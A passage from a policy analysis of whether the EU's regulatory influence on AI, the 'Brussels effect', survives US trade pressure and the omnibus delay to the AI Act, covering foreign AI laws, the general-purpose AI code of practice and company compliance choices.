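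The Brussels effect needs no threats, whereas Washington has used tariffs, so the two are not the mirror images that the phrase suggests. By Allison and Rugova's own test, domestic worries seem to have mattered more than American pressure so far. The EU has loosened the laws that European businesses complained about most. The laws that Washington attacked most are still in force, and the Commission has continued to issue fines under them.

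In their CSIS analysis, Moon Nguyen and Philip Luck think that the US has drawn a similar conclusion. Since it cannot undo EU rules at their source, it is trying to stop them from spreading. Its trade agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia and Malaysia bar those countries from imposing digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, or adopting measures that discriminate against American digital services. The clauses do not mention laws like the DMA, but Nguyen and Luck believe those are the target. The wording is broad enough to let Washington decide what counts as discrimination. Only Malaysia's agreement reserves a right to regulate in the public interest.

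Nguyen and Luck attribute the urgency of this campaign to "the perceived acceleration of the Brussels Effect", since several large economies have proposed or are considering laws that resemble the DMA. If they are right, officials in Washington believed that EU influence was growing while many commentators in Europe were announcing its end. Nguyen and Luck call this inference about motives only likely, but some statements by US officials support it. Bloomberg's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) quotes the December threat against European service companies, in which US officials promised "a similar approach to other countries that pursue an EU-style strategy". But the clauses and the threat mainly concern the regulation of large platforms, so they are weak evidence of whether governments still want to copy the AI Act.

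The campaign could still weaken the de jure Brussels effect, because a country that has signed such a clause may be unable to copy an EU law. Nguyen and Luck doubt that the campaign will work on larger economies. None of the six agreements had entered into force when they wrote, and Brazil had kept its digital markets bill despite an American trade investigation.

Companies may come under similar pressure. Bradford told Sogeti that following the strictest rules worldwide now "might earn them punishment elsewhere". That risk gives companies a reason to apply EU rules only in Europe, even if running two versions of a product costs more.

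### Did the EU yield, and was the change large?

MacCarthy and Propp wrote in December 2025 that the Commission "has not caved" to the Trump administration or the big technology companies. As evidence of a domestic motive, they quote the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, who on the day of the proposal spoke of giving EU businesses "more space to innovate and grow".

They also point to what the Commission did in the weeks after the proposal. On 3 December it opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's plan to limit other companies' AI services on WhatsApp. Two days later it fined X, and on 8 December it began examining whether Google had broken competition law by using publishers' material and YouTube videos for AI.

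Opening an investigation does not commit the Commission to a penalty, and in December 2025 it was fair to wonder whether these cases would lead anywhere. The Google fine of July 2026 came from a different case, but it showed that the Commission was still willing to punish a large American company after months of threats. American critics do not think the EU has yielded either. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants the US to retaliate if talks fail, complains of the EU's "entrenched intransigence". The timing of the omnibus also fits a domestic explanation, since the Commission first promised to cut reporting duties in March 2023, almost two years before Trump returned to office.

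The debate often confuses whether the Commission yielded to pressure with how much the omnibus changes. A government can make a large change for its own reasons or a small one under threat. The investigations and fines are evidence that the Commission did not yield, but they are not evidence of how much protection the omnibus removes.

The Commission defends the package as "simplification, not deregulation", a description MacCarthy and Propp find rather defensive. They largely agree with it on the AI half, because the package only delays the high-risk duties and national authorities can still act against a system that complies with the AI Act but proves dangerous. They consider some of the GDPR changes more significant. Echikson suggests that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen avoids the word "deregulation" because she spent her first term expanding these laws and does not want to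 appear to be giving in to Trump.

The evidence so far suggests that American pressure was not the main reason the EU loosened its AI and data rules, though it may have slowed a DMA case. The change to the AI Act was moderate, and the change to the GDPR will depend on Parliament.

This is only partly good news for the Brussels effect. If the EU had yielded to threats, other governments could still believe that its rules were sound and that it was too weak to keep them. A domestic change of mind suggests that the EU itself doubts whether strict rules are worth their cost, which may be a better reason not to copy them.

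MacCarthy and Propp criticise the omnibus as economic policy. They think the Commission is imitating the wrong part of the American approach, deregulation, when subsidies, tax credits and priority access to energy for data centres have done more for American technology companies.

### Bradford on Europe's market power

Bradford said in a debate at Carnegie Europe, a Brussels think tank, on 19 May 2026 that European leaders had tried "capitulation and submission", and that this had only taught the Trump administration that bullying works (Barkin and Bradford 2026, *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?*). This is too harsh a description of how the EU handled the DMA and DSA, because the Commission had refused to reopen either law. It fits the 2025 trade deal better, in which the EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports while cutting its own tariffs on most American industrial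 goods to zero.

Bradford wants the EU to negotiate from the strength of its market. She says many of the American technology giants earn 20–25% of their annual revenue there and would lose business if Europeans stopped trusting their services. Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group, who debated with her, stressed how heavily Europe depends on American cloud services, software, AI and military protection. Bradford accepts this but replies that the dependence is mutual. However, restricting American companies' access to the EU market would also hurt the many European businesses that rely on them.

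Bradford proposes an EU economic security council, modelled on the US National Security Council. It would bring together the national and EU leaders responsible for trade, defence, security and technology rules, whom she criticises for working separately. The steel dispute shows why this might help. The officials who enforce the DMA are not responsible for the steel industry, yet the US has penalised steel exporters for their decisions. A council could decide in advance how much of that harm the EU is willing to accept and how to retaliate against American companies.

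## Do other governments and companies still follow EU rules on AI?

Bradford herself thinks the Brussels effect has passed its peak. "The high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us", she said in a March interview in Capgemini Research Institute's *Navigating Tech Sovereignty in a Fractured World* (2026). She explained that a few years earlier even the Biden administration had leaned towards stricter rules for technology companies, but that Washington has since become hostile to foreign regulators and European leaders have begun to ask whether they regulate too heavily. She did not say that governments and companies had stopped following EU rules.

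Others think the effect was always going to be weaker for AI. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a November 2025 chapter for the European Liberal Forum, Mok points out that countries now want language models trained on their own languages, their own AI companies and control over their data. Governments with these ambitions have less reason to adopt rules written for Europe.

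### Doubts older than the omnibus

*The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) criticised the AI Act's design before it became law. The act takes its method from EU product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a machine that might injure its operator but poorly for fundamental rights, because some violations can't be quantified and others build up from many practices that each do little damage. Almada and Radu still expected the act to spread, and worried that other countries would copy a law that protects rights poorly.

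Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expected less imitation of EU rules. He thinks AI fits the Brussels effect less well than it fits "experimentalist governance", in which several governments face the same problem, none knows the best solution, and each tries its own while watching the others and copying what works. On this view, the EU learns from other countries about as much as they learn from it. His two main reasons are that the risks of AI are far more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies, and that the AI Act leaves too much to later decisions to be a good template. He wrote in August 2025 and considered it too early to test his forecast.

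The omnibus partly fits this account, since the EU treated its own law as provisional. But the EU moved the law's deadlines because its standards and authorities were late, not because another country had found a better approach.

### AI laws outside the EU

In 2025 Anda Bologa of CEPA looked for countries copying the AI Act and found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. Bologa also mentions Peru, which has two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them. Norway is adopting the act itself, but a treaty with the EU commits it to follow single-market law, so this is not the Brussels effect in Bradford's sense. The UK, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland all chose lighter rules. Bologa does not explain the method used to identify copies, so the count is only a rough guide.

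The figure was also slightly too high, because Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Brazil's Senate approved its bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, after industry had weakened some of the provisions on high-risk systems.

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act the same month, and the law took effect in January 2026. It borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires much less. According to Bologa, developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The highest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, whereas the AI Act's fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will start almost two years after Korea's duties did.

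More recent and much more detailed evidence comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, where no developer of the most powerful models has its headquarters, which leaves out the United States and China. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded what each one provided as of 30 July 2026 in four areas:

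- assessing the most serious risks of a general-purpose AI model
- evaluating models and verifying the results
- banning certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents.

Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models. Most duties fell on the companies that use or distribute AI, and the authorities in charge had usually received their powers before general-purpose AI existed. Kenya and Nigeria may go further, as both are drafting demanding rules for AI providers.

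Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, so the EU has at least influenced how governments discuss AI. But the Act's binding duties have hardly spread. The 22% figure probably overstates how much binding law exists outside the EU, because the sample includes the EU. The study also counts similar provisions without identifying where each government got the idea, so some of the overlap may come from other models, such as the G7's voluntary code.

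### Did the delay put other governments off?

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology*, a January 2026 paper from the Spanish think tank Funcas, warned that announcing a far-reaching law and then delaying it would weaken the EU's ability to shape AI governance, and that other jurisdictions might take their own approaches. In *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, a briefing for the development policy centre ECDPM, Kamath and Teevan ask what countries such as Kenya should think after working hard to meet EU data protection standards. They name no government that has changed its plans because of the omnibus.

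The timing suggests that the delay was not the main cause. Canada's bill lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, and Korea and Japan had already chosen lighter laws. Vietnam passed a risk-based AI law in December 2025, about three weeks after the proposal.

The omnibus did not change the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law. If countries were copying the AI Act less because the EU had weakened it, they should still be copying the DMA. CEPA's 2026 article *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* finds them hesitating over the DMA as well. Japan's law covers only Apple and Google, and only on a few issues. The UK accepted non-binding promises from the same two companies, and South Korea's government has refused to move forward with a platform bill that parliament had already weakened. The article attributes this hesitation to governments' new emphasis on growth,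 competition from AI and American pressure. All three would also discourage a government from copying the AI Act, whatever the EU did with its deadlines.

Amber Sinha, who directs EDRi, more broadly accuses the EU of compromising "its most unique asset", the trust that its regulation inspires, in *The Spillover Effects of EU’s Digital Deregulation Agenda* (2026). But the title refers to spillovers into the EU's own defence, environmental and labour policies. For example, looser defence procurement rules could let surveillance systems escape the AI Act's safeguards. Sinha gives no example of a foreign government that has lost trust in EU law.

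Some opponents of EU regulation think its influence abroad is still too great. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls this influence "regulatory imperialism". But the costs it describes come from laws modelled on the GDPR. On AI, it warns that poorer countries might adopt EU rules and urges them to find alternatives.

### California and New York

Whether the EU influenced two American state laws is less clear. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. The AI Act and its code of practice contain similar provisions. If the EU inspired these laws, its influence extends to the place where most leading AI companies are based.

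SB 53 differs from the AI Act in important ways, though. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, found that the laws also define harm differently. California's duties depend on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms with no direct EU counterpart.

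The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026: Return of the Brussels Effect* describes a "striking resemblance" between EU and Californian transparency rules. One of its examples is SB 243, a separate California law that requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human if users could be misled. The AI Act has a similar rule. But a resemblance does not show that California's lawmakers took the idea from Brussels. The safety rules in particular could have a common source, since 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks of this kind. Showing influence would require evidence from the drafting, such as legislators citing the EU text.

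The law firm Morrison Foerster says a business can study the EU and California rules together and build one compliance programme for the whole world. Similar laws in California therefore make it cheaper for companies to follow EU rules everywhere, even if California wrote its laws independently.

### What companies do

The main evidence of a revival comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a June 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, uses the same data to argue that it is too early to dismiss the effect. It predicts that many companies will find separate systems for separate markets too complex and legally risky, and will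 adopt the AI Act as their global benchmark because it is the strictest law.

The 47% is a share of about 205 companies. Only 13% of the companies in the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those referred to the act. Roughly 96 of the 205 are outside the EU, or 3% of the whole sample, and about 34 of those are American. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

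Citing a law is also different from applying it worldwide. The act legally binds many companies outside the EU, because it covers foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU, although Hajdari writes that companies outside the EU have no legal obligation to follow it. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this legal reach from the other ways EU standards spread. Nagrath (2026) complains in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published after the delay became law, that the act still imposes significant costs on American companies. Those costs show that the act binds companies that serve Europe, but the de facto Brussels effect begins only when those companies also apply its rules to customers elsewhere.

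The code of practice for general-purpose AI models is better evidence of whether companies follow EU rules, because the omnibus did not postpone the duties it covers. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they comply.

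Signing does not oblige a company to apply the code outside Europe. Whether it does so depends largely on whether compliance can differ between markets, and Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to split than data protection was. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and it then made no sense to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for Europe, because two levels of paperwork cost little compared with the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that signatories will treat the code as their global baseline because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

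Both can be right about different parts of the code. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, users in Brazil get the same protection as users in Belgium. A summary of the training data or a file for the AI Office can be limited to Europe. Christoph accepts an exception for the most powerful models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model. The rules for these models are also the part of the code that xAI signed. But the large developers had safety policies before the code existed, so a company that tests its models everywhere may be following its own policy. The code has a de facto effect only where it makes developers do more than they would have done anyway.

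Some companies also seem to treat Europe separately. Bradford mentions social media companies that switch off features there to comply with the GDPR or the DSA, and cloud providers that offer special "sovereign" services to European clients. She expects more region-specific versions if countries' rules continue to diverge. In AI, Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the DMA, and Martens blames the GDPR for similar delays to several models. The AI Act was not the reason in either case. Companies can therefore split their products by region when an EU rule is burdensome enough, though Apple's eventual launch suggests that the European market is hard to give up for long.

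### A hiring-software company before and after the delay

The omnibus postponed the compliance deadline for high-risk AI systems used in employment, as Baker McKenzie's *Political agreement reached on Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms. An American company that sells applicant-ranking software to employers in the EU and the US, for example, now has until December 2027 to comply instead of August 2026.

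The delay does not change the size of the EU market. European employers will buy as much recruitment software as before. The company also cannot avoid the act by moving its headquarters, because the act applies as long as employers use the rankings in the EU.

The EU could improve its regulatory capacity by using the extra sixteen months to finish the standards and set up the missing authorities. That would make the duties more credible in December 2027 than they would have been in 2026. If the EU does not finish this work, companies will have good reason to expect another delay.

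The wording of the AI Act's duties for hiring software has not changed, but until they apply, the strictest rule written specifically for such software may be New York City's, which has required an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023. The GDPR still limits fully automated decisions about applicants in Europe. But until then, a company looking for one standard to follow worldwide has less reason to choose the AI Act's.

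The delay also affects whether the company keeps one version of its product. If it had already begun preparing for 2026 by testing its software for bias and adding a screen on which recruiters can overrule the ranking, it would probably include these improvements in the US version too, because removing them would take extra work. It would still need the technical file and registration only for the EU. A company that had not started preparing can now launch its old version in the EU before December 2027 and use the exemption for systems already on the market. Because a significant redesign would end the exemption, the company then has an incentive to leave the European version unchanged while it improves the American one. The omnibus could therefore encourage companies to run separate products, the opposite of the Brussels effect, although few AI companies can leave a product unchanged for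 long.

How a company sells its software may matter more than when the EU rules take effect. Brookings' 2022 analysis *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted that the rules for high-risk AI systems would spread beyond the EU when the systems are part of international online platforms, and much less when they are local or made for individual customers. A recruitment website that ranks applicants from many countries with a single algorithm would find it hard to treat European applicants separately. A company that builds a different model for each employer could follow the EU rules only for its European customers, whether or not the rules are delayed.

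### Partners instead of imitators

If fewer countries copy EU law, the EU can try to write rules together with them. Mok calls the Brussels effect "relatively passive", because it relies on the market to attract companies, and proposes replacing it with an active "Brussels Agenda". Under this plan, the EU would keep its commitment to human rights and the rule of law, put more effort into global standards than into regulation, and defend the system in which companies, researchers and civil society help to govern the internet. Mok thinks the Trump administration's retreat from international cooperation has left a gap that China will fill if the EU does not.

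Kamath and Teevan prefer rules that are built into the technology, and want the EU to develop open protocols and technical standards with India, Brazil and Japan. In India, for example, people can manage consent to the use of their data through a shared technical system. The EU is introducing a digital identity wallet that could serve as a similar foundation. Developing protocols together would give the partner countries a say in the rules, which they never had under the Brussels effect.

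According to Kamath and Teevan, after widespread criticism Brazil dropped a bill that resembled the EU's Digital Markets Act and drafted another with ideas from Germany, Japan and the UK. This is close to the selective borrowing that Crum predicted, though the bills concern competition law rather than AI.

A partnership would be difficult because the proposed partners want different things. Japan's government says it aims "to avoid excessive regulation" of AI. India's data protection law relies more on consent than the GDPR does and lacks the general "legitimate interest" basis that the EU now wants to confirm for AI training. The partners could agree on a common format for recording consent and still disagree about when a company needs it. The EU would have to persuade governments that have already chosen a different level of protection, whereas the Brussels effect let it set a high level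 without their agreement.
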